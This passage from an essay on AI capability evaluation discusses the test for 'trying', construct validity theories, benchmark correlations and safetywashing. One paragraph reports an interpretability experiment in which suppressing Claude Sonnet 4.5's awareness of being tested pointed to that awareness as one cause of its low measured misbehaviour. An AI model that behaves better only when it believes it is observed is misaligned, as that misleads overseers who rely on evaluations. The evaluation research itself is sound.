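The 99% score overstated how reliable GPT-5.2 was, but the model evidently can predict what many programs do, since memorised answers alone wouldn't have given it 80% on new inputs. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of programs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its mistakes had been spread evenly and independently.

### The conditional analysis and the test for trying

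Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability is designed to exclude coincidental successes. They count an output as a case of "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. A model is able to do the task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs are reliably correct across queries when it tries.

They also propose a behavioural test for whether an output meets that part, which makes small changes to the input:

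- If the change matters to the task, the output should change. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23.
- If the change doesn't matter to the task, the output should stay the same. A model that is adding should give the same answer when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34".

The model told to output 57 fails the first part of the test because it still answers "57" when 24 replaces 23. The model told to output a random number will probably fail the second part. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same two kinds of change to distinguish memorised answers from reasoning.

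To test whether a model is adding, the evaluator has to change the numbers in a way that alters the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57, so a model that is adding should repeat its answer.

The full evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Choose the queries and the success condition.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every query under each set.
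4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tried.

#### Two-digit addition

Suppose an evaluator chooses 200 pairs of two-digit numbers and decides that "reliably" means at least 95% of the time. She uses three prompts and compares only the final answers.

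| Prompt | Correct out of 200 | Discarded | Kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 153 | 30 | 170 | 153 (90%) |
| The question with a request to show working | 192 | 4 | 196 | 192 (98%) |
| The question after an instruction to output the sum | 200 | 200 | 0 | – |

When an evaluator gives the model only the question, it replies 30 times that it would be happy to help with arithmetic. She discards these outputs because the reply stays the same when she changes the numbers. She keeps some wrong answers. For 27 + 35, the model answers 52, which is the result of adding without carrying the 1. It answers 53 when she replaces 27 with 28, and 52 again when she asks for "the sum of 27 and 35". Because the answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, the model was trying to add and failed.

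The model gets its highest ordinary score when the prompt contains the answers, but none of those outputs passes the test for trying. When asked to show its working, the model succeeds in 98% of its attempts, so the evaluator concludes that it can add two-digit numbers.

### How discarding outputs can inflate a claim

Discarding a failure is fair when the model hasn't attempted the task. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, and told the models how to decode them. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the rewritten problems. An ordinary score counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal shows little about whether the model can do the mathematics.

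But a model may also fail the test for trying because the task is hard for it. Suppose another model correctly adds 100 pairs of numbers that need no carrying. On 100 pairs that need carrying, it gives 90 wrong answers that change whenever the evaluator rewords the question, so she discards them. Its answers to the other ten are stable, and five are right. Of the 110 answers she keeps, 105 (95.5%) are correct. By her standard, the model can add two-digit numbers, even though it got only 52.5% of all the sums right and almost always fails when it has to carry.

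A strict evaluator can discard correct answers in the same way. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 95% to 79% on 100 questions, so at least 16 correct answers became wrong. If typing errors count as irrelevant changes, the evaluator would discard those answers as cases where the model wasn't trying. It would be more natural to say that the model tried both times and was easily confused. The protocol would then leave out evidence of unreliability instead of counting it against the model.

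Harding and Sharadin recognise part of the problem and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. An evaluator can reduce it further by reporting how many outputs she discarded and the results for each type of problem. In the carrying example, these figures would immediately show what had gone wrong.

A model that never tries is a harder case. Developers train models on human ratings to discourage outputs such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try, because a suitable prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever led to an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say it had lost the ability. The protocol couldn't settle the matter, because there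 would be no attempts to examine. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment requiring that the model be likely to do something that leads to success.

### Judgement in choosing the changes

Some tasks allow few or no irrelevant changes. Harding and Sharadin give the example of translation, where any change to a sentence may change its correct translation. An evaluator can still reword the instruction around the sentence, but a model that has memorised a published translation of that sentence may pass this check without being able to translate anything else. Even when an item can be reworded, it is unclear how much rewording would prevent a model from recognising one it has memorised.

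The evaluator also has to decide which changes are fair. Harding and Sharadin allow only changes that the model could meet in the setting of interest. If an auctioneer sells only vases that Kevin has already memorised, Kevin can detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss of advantage per move was about 16 times as large in positions unlike its training data as in familiar ones. An evaluator might reasonably leave out the unfamiliar positions when testing whether GPT-5 can comment on common openings for a website, but not when testing whether it can play chess well.

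"Best explained by" requires a further judgement, because evaluators can compare only the explanations they have thought of. BERT's 84% looked like evidence of inference until researchers thought of the shortcuts and wrote sentences to test for them. Choosing the test in advance stops an evaluator from adjusting it to get the result she wants, but it doesn't help her notice a shortcut she hasn't thought of.

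A conclusion that a model lacks a capability is also provisional, because the definition requires only that some suitable background conditions exist, and an evaluator can never try them all. An evaluator who stopped at the first prompt would have taken GPT-5.2's 14.77% on crashing programs for a lack of ability.

### Is the added content only more test results?

Every check of whether a model is trying is another run of the model, so someone who holds the broad summary view can accept much of this analysis. She can say that "able to add" summarises results on both the original questions and altered ones. Two papers define capability through such results, without assuming anything hidden inside the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires performance to stay above a baseline and to hold up under small changes in queries and prompts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability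 Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost identically on the original inputs but very differently on the new ones. Under the strict summary view, a claim about the original scores covers only those scores, so it leaves out this difference.

As in the SWE-bench audits, the evaluator also needs a standard that doesn't come from the test results. She has to know what addition is to know that replacing "+" with "plus" doesn't change the correct answer and that replacing 23 with 24 does. This knowledge is about arithmetic, not the model, so it is compatible with the broad summary view.

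Harding and Sharadin disagree with even the broad view about capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They accept that no behavioural test can distinguish genuine understanding of language from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together if both lead to the same outputs under all conditions, but they don't conclude that the two are the same capability. An evaluator may have to look inside the model and intervene on its processing to find out which better explains the outputs.

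For addition, such a difference may not matter. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model that had stored every sum would pass all the checks without calculating anything. Harding and Sharadin write that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the model with the stored sums can add two-digit numbers. It would lack the capability only if the capability were defined as calculating the sums.

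## Do constructs get their content from theory, from causes or from the uses of scores?

An evaluator testing whether a model can add knows what addition is, but one testing whether it can reason has no agreed definition to work from. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with human abilities since the 1950s. Some define an ability by its place in a theory, and some require it to cause the test scores. Others ask only whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores.

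Suppose an evaluator builds a reasoning benchmark of 600 problems, which involve continuing number sequences (such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and planning routes with several stops. One model solves 85% of them, and the evaluator reports that it has strong reasoning ability. On the strict summary view, her report means only that the model solved 85% of these problems.

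### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. Its laws may connect constructs with one another, constructs with observable things, or observable things with one another. In their view, a construct is scientifically admissible only if at least some laws in its network involve something observable.

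A small network for the reasoning benchmark could contain four laws:

- Models that reason better solve more sequence, logic and planning problems.
- Models that reason better tend to have better working memory, which is the ability to keep track of information while using it.
- Models with better working memory can repeat longer lists of digits backwards.
- Reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence, which is skill in dealing with emotions.

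In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) uses the links with memory and emotional intelligence in his own example. If the link with memory is strong, models with higher benchmark scores should repeat longer lists. A claim about reasoning ability therefore has consequences that don't follow from the 600 answers, and it could be false even if every answer is recorded correctly.

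Suppose the evaluator tests 40 models and finds no relation between their benchmark scores and the lists they can repeat. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction:

- The test doesn't measure the construct. For example, some models may have memorised the benchmark's problems.
- The network is wrong. A language model can draw on its whole prompt at every step, so its reasoning may depend less on memory than a person's does.
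- The experiment was a poor test of the prediction. If all 40 models repeat every list perfectly, their memory scores can't rise with anything.

The failed prediction doesn't show which explanation is right. Cronbach and Meehl advise the researcher to consider how much earlier evidence supports the test and how much supports the theory. If she changes either, she needs new data, because she may only have fitted the theory to her first sample. Someone who only wants to use the benchmark should stop relying on it until the conflict is resolved.

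If the evaluator removes the link between reasoning and memory, she changes what she means by "reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use "aggressiveness" differently. One counts only open assault, while the other also counts repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Evaluators who want to settle a dispute about reasoning therefore have to publish their networks along with their scores.

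A network can also set bounds on how much of the variation in test scores a construct explains. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and they define creativity as independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, and creativity can explain at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for creativity's share.

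#### How a network goes beyond a list of tests

Cronbach and Meehl accept that some constructs are little more than summaries. A researcher who only lists tests that correlate with one another hasn't used a construct. Once he describes what the tests have in common, he is guessing how other tests will turn out. In their example, he finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities correlate with one another, but not with reaction time and some other tests, and he concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test with wooden blocks, for which the examiner mimes the instructions, turns out to correlate with the first group. This shows that his description was wrong, even though the correlations he had found were correct. The example is still compatible with the broad summary view.

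Cronbach and Meehl give another example that is harder to summarise. Psychologists developed one scale of a personality questionnaire from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores were later found among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl say that clinicians who knew the questionnaire would readily have guessed these results, though their evidence for this is mostly informal. They challenge the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. Craig's theorem suggests that a list of all the theory's observable consequences could in principle replace the theory, but someone would need the theory to write the list.

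Networks also help with Bridgman's problem that each measurement procedure defines its own concept. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, although they can't measure both in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl hold that the two are the same quantity if they have the same place in the theory, even if nobody can compare the procedures directly.

### A property that causes the scores

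Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two conditions for a valid test. The property it measures must exist, and differences in that property must cause differences in the scores. On this account, the claim that a model has strong reasoning ability implies that models have this ability to different degrees and that their benchmark scores differ as a result. The claim would be wrong if no such ability existed. The benchmark would also be invalid if its scores differed only because some models had seen more of the problems in training.

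Correlations alone can't establish such a cause, because differences in developers' budgets could also make scores rise together. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom and colleagues that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". A network can sometimes expose this kind of misleading correlation, though, because it may also require two scores to be unrelated. Large budgets would probably improve emotional intelligence scores too, which would contradict the fourth law in the evaluator's network.

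The causal account is the clearest alternative to the summary view, because two evaluators who agree on every test result can still disagree about what caused them. Their disagreement is hard to settle, however. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone could know that it is. The difficulty of finding a cause is therefore not enough to refute their definition.

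Freiesleben objects that nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal property, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers two ways a defender of the causal account might retreat. She could stop attributing capabilities to language models, but then people would lose a useful way of describing and predicting what models do. Or she could say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour. But a model's behaviour on memory tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on logic problems, so her account would become much like the network account.

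These objections are strong against the idea of a single inner faculty of reasoning, but weaker against the claim that a model's dispositions have some causal basis in its weights. Even if true, that claim doesn't show that "reasoning" is a good name for the basis.

### An argument from the score to its use

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined several traditional types of validity into one concept that covers what scores mean, the values involved in acting on them, and the social consequences of using them. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, proposed that anyone who interprets or uses a score should set out the argument for doing so. On Kane's approach, evaluators should ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a reasoning benchmark's scores, rather than whether the benchmark is valid in general.

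*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which Freiesleben wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, adapts Kane's approach to machine learning. The researcher defines the inference she wants to make and states the conditions under which it would hold. She then looks for evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. If a firm wanted to use the reasoning benchmark to choose a model for filling in tax forms, its argument might look like this:

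| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on similar problems | The problems are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other reasoning benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems, and the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at reasoning | The problems capture the essential aspects of reasoning and represent its different kinds, and the metric reflects success at it |
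| Decision | The firm should choose it for tax forms | The rule for choosing serves the firm's aims, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

One failed condition can undermine the whole argument. For example, if the problems were in the model's training data, its score may not even generalise to similar problems, so the firm has little reason to trust the model with tax forms. For a theoretical property such as reasoning, the paper also requires a theory that explains the property and its relations to others, and test data that represent the observable attributes the theory connects with it. Kane's approach therefore still requires a theory, but it lets the researcher choose which one.

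The paper's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When a later team rebuilt the test set using the same method, models did 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image benchmarks gave similar rankings but different absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence of which models are better, but not of how often they would make mistakes elsewhere. The 85% score on the reasoning benchmark could have the same limitation.

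Interpreting low scores also requires an argument. In a challenge for social scientists, 160 models used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The low scores may partly reflect gaps in the data, so they don't establish that such outcomes are unpredictable. Researchers who interviewed 40 of the families found errors in the records and important facts that the survey had missed, such as a child's support from people outside her immediate family. Similarly, if every current model failed the reasoning benchmark, the cause might be flawed test questions, so the result wouldn't establish a limit on what language models can do.

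Generalisation and extrapolation go beyond the strict summary view but not the broad one. Whether the conclusion about reasoning also goes beyond the broad view depends on the researcher's theory. Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people infer from scores and offer little help in working out what reasoning is.

Including the uses of scores in validity is also controversial. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the term then covers both support for an interpretation and support for a use, which he considers incompatible concerns. Suppose the reasoning benchmark works perfectly, but the firm's choice of model exposes customers' tax records to a developer with poor security. The poor security is a good reason to choose another model, but it doesn't show that the first one reasons badly.

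Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that an interpretation can remain valid when its use is unacceptable. They still consider consequences part of a responsible validity analysis, because the harm a mistake would do affects how much evidence to demand. That is sensible, since an error on a tax form does more harm than an error in a puzzle. But a higher standard of evidence changes how confident the firm should be that the model can reason, not what that claim means.

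### A human theory for language models

Freiesleben argues that nomological networks suit current research on language models best. They don't require anyone to show that reasoning exists inside a model, and they give a fuller account of what reasoning is than an argument about score use does. He recommends writing down the network before building the benchmark, because researchers who start with whatever test items are available may leave out important parts of the construct.

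For reasoning, he starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported theory in its field. The theory has three levels. The lowest contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and the middle contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, which explains why the broad capabilities tend to correlate.

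Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each task, then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning. By itself, that average is only an index of its parts. Freiesleben counts it as a measure of reasoning only if it is related to scores for memory and other capabilities as the theory predicts. Researchers can check this statistically, and if the predicted relations don't hold, they have to revise the benchmarks or the theory's network of relations.

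He prefers a human theory because people who hear that a model "reasons well" will understand the phrase as they would for a person. They may expect the model to have a good memory, for example. A network based on human abilities makes such expectations explicit, so researchers can test whether they hold.

#### Human structure may not carry over

Freiesleben acknowledges that language models may be organised differently from people, and mentions studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Processing speed is another likely problem. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson point out in *Position* that a person's response time reflects how she thinks, whereas an AI system's usually depends on hardware, network delays and how many requests the computer handles at once. A company could make a model respond twice as fast by buying better chips, without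 changing its answers.

Jo and Wilson suggest that the amount of computation a model uses, such as the number of reasoning tokens it writes, could be more informative. But the amount of computation shows how much work the model does on a problem, not how fast it works, so it would have a different place in the network.

Freiesleben expects researchers to revise the human network where necessary, and he accepts that each revision changes the meaning of "reasoning". That change in meaning weakens his reason for starting with a human theory. If researchers drop the links to memory and speed, the word no longer means what ordinary readers take it to mean, but if they keep those links, a model that solves very hard logic problems may not count as a good reasoner. Evaluators can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by telling readers which expectations no longer apply.

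He also recommends that when results conflict with the network, researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first. This is reasonable while many benchmarks have little evidence behind them, as the review of 445 benchmarks found. But if researchers replaced the benchmark after every failed prediction, no result could count against the human theory. Cronbach and Meehl rule this out, saying that nobody can keep claiming a test reflects a construct after repeated negative results.

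#### A loose network fits more than one property

A network with few links may not determine what a word means. Cronbach and Meehl admitted this about their field, writing that psychologists wouldn't know precisely what anxiety is until they had discovered all the laws involving it. The four laws for reasoning could also be true of familiarity with puzzle books. Models that had read many of these books would solve more sequences and logic problems, might be good at repeating lists backwards, and needn't understand emotions any better.

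Freiesleben reports that Borsboom and colleagues think this method can unambiguously identify few, if any, psychological terms. He replies that psychologists have had to work with simple networks because testing the same people on many constructs is hard, whereas researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same language models.

Extra benchmarks would help in the puzzle-book case, because a newly invented kind of puzzle should be hard for a model that relies on familiarity. But somebody first has to think of familiarity as a rival explanation, just as researchers had to think of BERT's shortcuts before they could test for them. Running more benchmarks also doesn't establish which scores ought to be related.

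Freiesleben has a further reply to the causal account. If a model's reasoning has an internal cause, that cause should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. If there is no such cause, the agreement still gives researchers some justification for using psychological words. This reply brings him close to the broad summary view. He says networks translate the meaning of capabilities into statistical constraints on benchmarks, and a defender of that view could accept such constraints.

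### The same answers under different theories

Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who reads a score as a capability already relies on a theory of capability, usually without saying so. An evaluator who averages a model's answers typically assumes that its mistakes are random. This may be roughly true of people, but language models make systematic mistakes that depend on wording, settings and context. For the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson write the score on question $i$ as

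$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying performance on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance. With only one wording, an evaluator can't separate the first two terms. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of repeated runs, its underlying rate could be 70% with a helpful wording or 90% with an unhelpful one. Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, and they use rewordings to approximate that average.

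Seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered questions from eight tasks, such as choosing a rhyming word or spotting sarcasm, with each question asked in its original wording and 20 new ones. Scores for the original wording differed from the averages over the new wordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied by model and task. On questions about causation, the smaller Gemma model scored higher than the larger one with the original wording but lower with the new ones.

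A smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found differences of roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger ones on difficult science questions. All these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures don't show how much wording matters for the leading models.

Jo and Wilson also analysed the same answers under different theories of which skills each task requires. The models did badly at recommending a film similar to four others. Under one theory, this could be explained only by low scores for social reasoning. The other theory added world knowledge as a skill, so many of the mistakes could be attributed to a lack of it, and the models scored markedly higher for social reasoning.

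Jo and Wilson don't claim that either theory is correct. On the strict summary view, neither theory can be correct or incorrect, because the two analyses only compress the same answers in different ways. But the theories lead to different expectations about a test that nobody has run, in which the prompt includes a description of every film. If the models' main problem was ignorance of the films, they should do much better on this test. If they are poor at social reasoning, they should continue to struggle. The original answers can't show which expectation is right.

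Some developers may not need to choose between such theories, because they use benchmarks only to check whether a change has improved a model. Jo and Wilson accept this use but say it still involves assumptions about which differences in scores matter and which are noise. Those assumptions become more important when someone cites the same score as evidence of a general capability.

### Causes found inside models

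A defender of the causal account can look for the missing causes inside models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, often by altering a part and seeing what changes. Freiesleben mentions such work on addition, places such as Paris, and objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The addition study that he cites is a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Angles can be used to add, as on a clock. If someone turns the hour hand forward from twelve by three hours and then by four, it points to seven. An evaluator who claimed that a model using trigonometry adds by carrying digits would be wrong even if the model got every sum right. Her claim has content beyond the test results, and interpretability research can provide evidence against it.

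Addition is a much narrower capability than reasoning. Suppose researchers found separate mechanisms for the sequence, logic and planning problems in the reasoning benchmark, and disabling any one of them affected only its own kind of problem. All the scores would have internal causes, but no single cause would correspond to "reasoning". The causal account would have a much stronger case if disabling one mechanism made a model worse at all three kinds of problem but not at, say, spelling. Freiesleben considers the existing evidence for such high-level capabilities fragmentary. Even if researchers found a reasoning mechanism in one model, they would have to find it in the others before they could say that it explains the models' ranking.

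Anthropic ran an experiment in which it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition that it was being tested. The experiment suggests that this recognition was one cause of the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured. On the causal account, this is a reason not to treat those rates as a pure measure of the model's propensity to misbehave.

The experiment didn't identify what inside the model produces the misbehaviour itself, so it doesn't establish that the model has a single propensity of this kind. Interpretability research can therefore cast doubt on a construct claim more easily than it can confirm one. Researchers can challenge the claim by finding something else that affects the scores, but to confirm it they have to find the property the evaluator named.

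## Do constructs predict results on tests that did not define them?

An evaluator can check whether her reasoning scores predict results on other tests, even if she can't find "reasoning" inside a model. Suppose she ranks 40 models using her 600 problems, then gives the same models logic puzzles that somebody else wrote. On the strict summary view, her ranking implies nothing about the puzzles. If the models she ranked highest also do best on the puzzles, "strong reasoning ability" was useful for predicting results beyond her 600 problems.

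A successful prediction doesn't show that a researcher has found a property inside the models, because a good summary of past results may also predict new ones. The average rainfall of past Aprils is a fair guide to next April's, but it doesn't cause the rain. In an AI example from Zhu, a predictor that used only models' release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores on benchmarks of paid work, even though a release date isn't an ability.

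### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists look at how several tests correlate with one another. A construct has convergent validity if different tests of it correlate strongly, and discriminant validity if those tests correlate only weakly with tests of other constructs. For example, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and a test of whether models refuse harmful requests should rank them differently.

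Tests can also agree because they share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every construct by every method to find out. Suppose an evaluator tests reasoning and refusal, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. Here are two invented sets of correlations between the models' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

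| Pair of tests | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning tests, different formats | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Two refusal tests, different formats | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and refusal, both multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning and refusal, both written | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning and refusal, different formats | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The results in Set 1 support the names of the tests. In Set 2, a model's rank on the multiple-choice reasoning test predicts its rank on the multiple-choice refusal test well, but predicts its rank on the other reasoning test poorly. "Good at multiple choice" would therefore describe a high score better than "good at reasoning".

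### Reasoning and knowledge

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Benchmark builders describe their constructs in many ways, so the researchers grouped similar constructs under eleven labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores barely differed and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

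Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models fairly consistently. But, except for summarisation, their rankings often matched those of benchmarks with other capability labels just as well. A model's rank on a knowledge benchmark predicted its rank on a reasoning benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark did.

The researchers also predicted individual answers. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers and fitted two versions of the Rasch model to the rest. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

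Using separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. The mixed pairs gained less than the reasoning pairs, although they should have gained the most if reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct.

This is evidence against treating these benchmarks' two labels as names for separate abilities. It is weaker evidence that models have no separate reasoning and knowledge abilities, because many reasoning questions also require knowledge. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of models' overall strength, which they suggest doing in future. If strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, that difference can hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

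Format mattered more than the label in some comparisons. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers estimated how much a shared label and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When they only separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer added to the correlation. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the refusal benchmarks that use written answers, much as in Set 2.

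Correlations can also show that a benchmark has the wrong name. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and companies releasing commercial models often report accuracy on it as their only measure of bias. A typical item describes a man and a woman going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore improve its model's "bias" result by making the model better at reading passages.

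### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues had raised this worry about safety benchmarks two years earlier, in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They used the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, and chose the weighted sum of those scores that set the models furthest apart. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as their measure of each model's general capability.

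They then correlated general capability with scores on safety benchmarks. For alignment, they used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of whether a model gives answers that people prefer. MT-Bench correlated with capability at 0.79 and Chatbot Arena at 0.62, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also correlated with the amount of computation used to train the models, at 0.80 and 0.62 respectively, so someone who knew only that amount could have guessed fairly well which models would score higher on alignment.

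People prefer competent answers, so these correlations are unsurprising. They are a good reason not to cite a higher MT-Bench score as evidence of a safer model. A developer with more money might spend more on both alignment and capability, so the correlations don't show that the two are the same thing.

A low correlation with capability is even weaker evidence of a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Randomly assigned safety scores would also be unrelated to capability.

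Desai and colleagues later studied more benchmarks and newer models, and found more mixed results. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that shared their label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

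Weak agreement between tests isn't a fault in a formative construct. A bias score, for example, could combine several unrelated kinds of unfairness, and a company would then have to test each kind it cared about.

### What a common factor shows

In most of these studies, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers can summarise this pattern with a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the shared variation as possible. The same pattern could arise in several ways, so it does not by itself show that this number measures general intelligence.

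Kearns analyzed results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for model size.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a correlation a third quantity explains. If two benchmarks correlate at $r_{12}$, and they correlate with model size $z$ at $r_{1z}$ and $r_{2z}$, then the correlation that remains after adjusting for size is

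$$r_{12\cdot z}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1z}\,r_{2z}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1z}^2)(1-r_{2z}^2)}}$$

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with size, their correlation after controlling for size is $(0.80-0.49)/0.51$, or about 0.61. Size explains some of the agreement between the benchmarks, but most of it remains. Kearns found something similar with a more elaborate adjustment, which lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

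Kearns's own model lets size influence several abilities, and transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit of 100%. Its largest factor accounts for only 41% of the shared variation, which he takes as evidence that the dominant factor was illusory. But the largest factor also fell to 41% when he transformed the scores without including size, so the transformation seems to explain most of the drop. The three largest factors in the full model also still rise with size.

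His prediction test also suggests that the scores reflect more than size. He left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lower 80% of scores on that task and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his model, 1.47 with a rival method that also estimates abilities from the other tasks, and 3.56 with size alone. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.637$), and a single task produced about 70% of it. Without that task, the errors are 0.89, 0.99 and 2.35, so results on other tasks still predict scores much better than size does.

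Developers don't publish parameter counts for many leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead, with data from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release dates explained about half of the differences between models on this factor.

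Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced the largest factor's share to 59.6%. With so few configurations, the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. It is also unclear whether evaluators should remove the effect of date. Newer models have better data and training methods, so the adjustment may remove real ability. Similarly, older children are better at reading and arithmetic than younger ones, and adjusting for age would weaken the correlation between the two skills even though the older children's progress is real.

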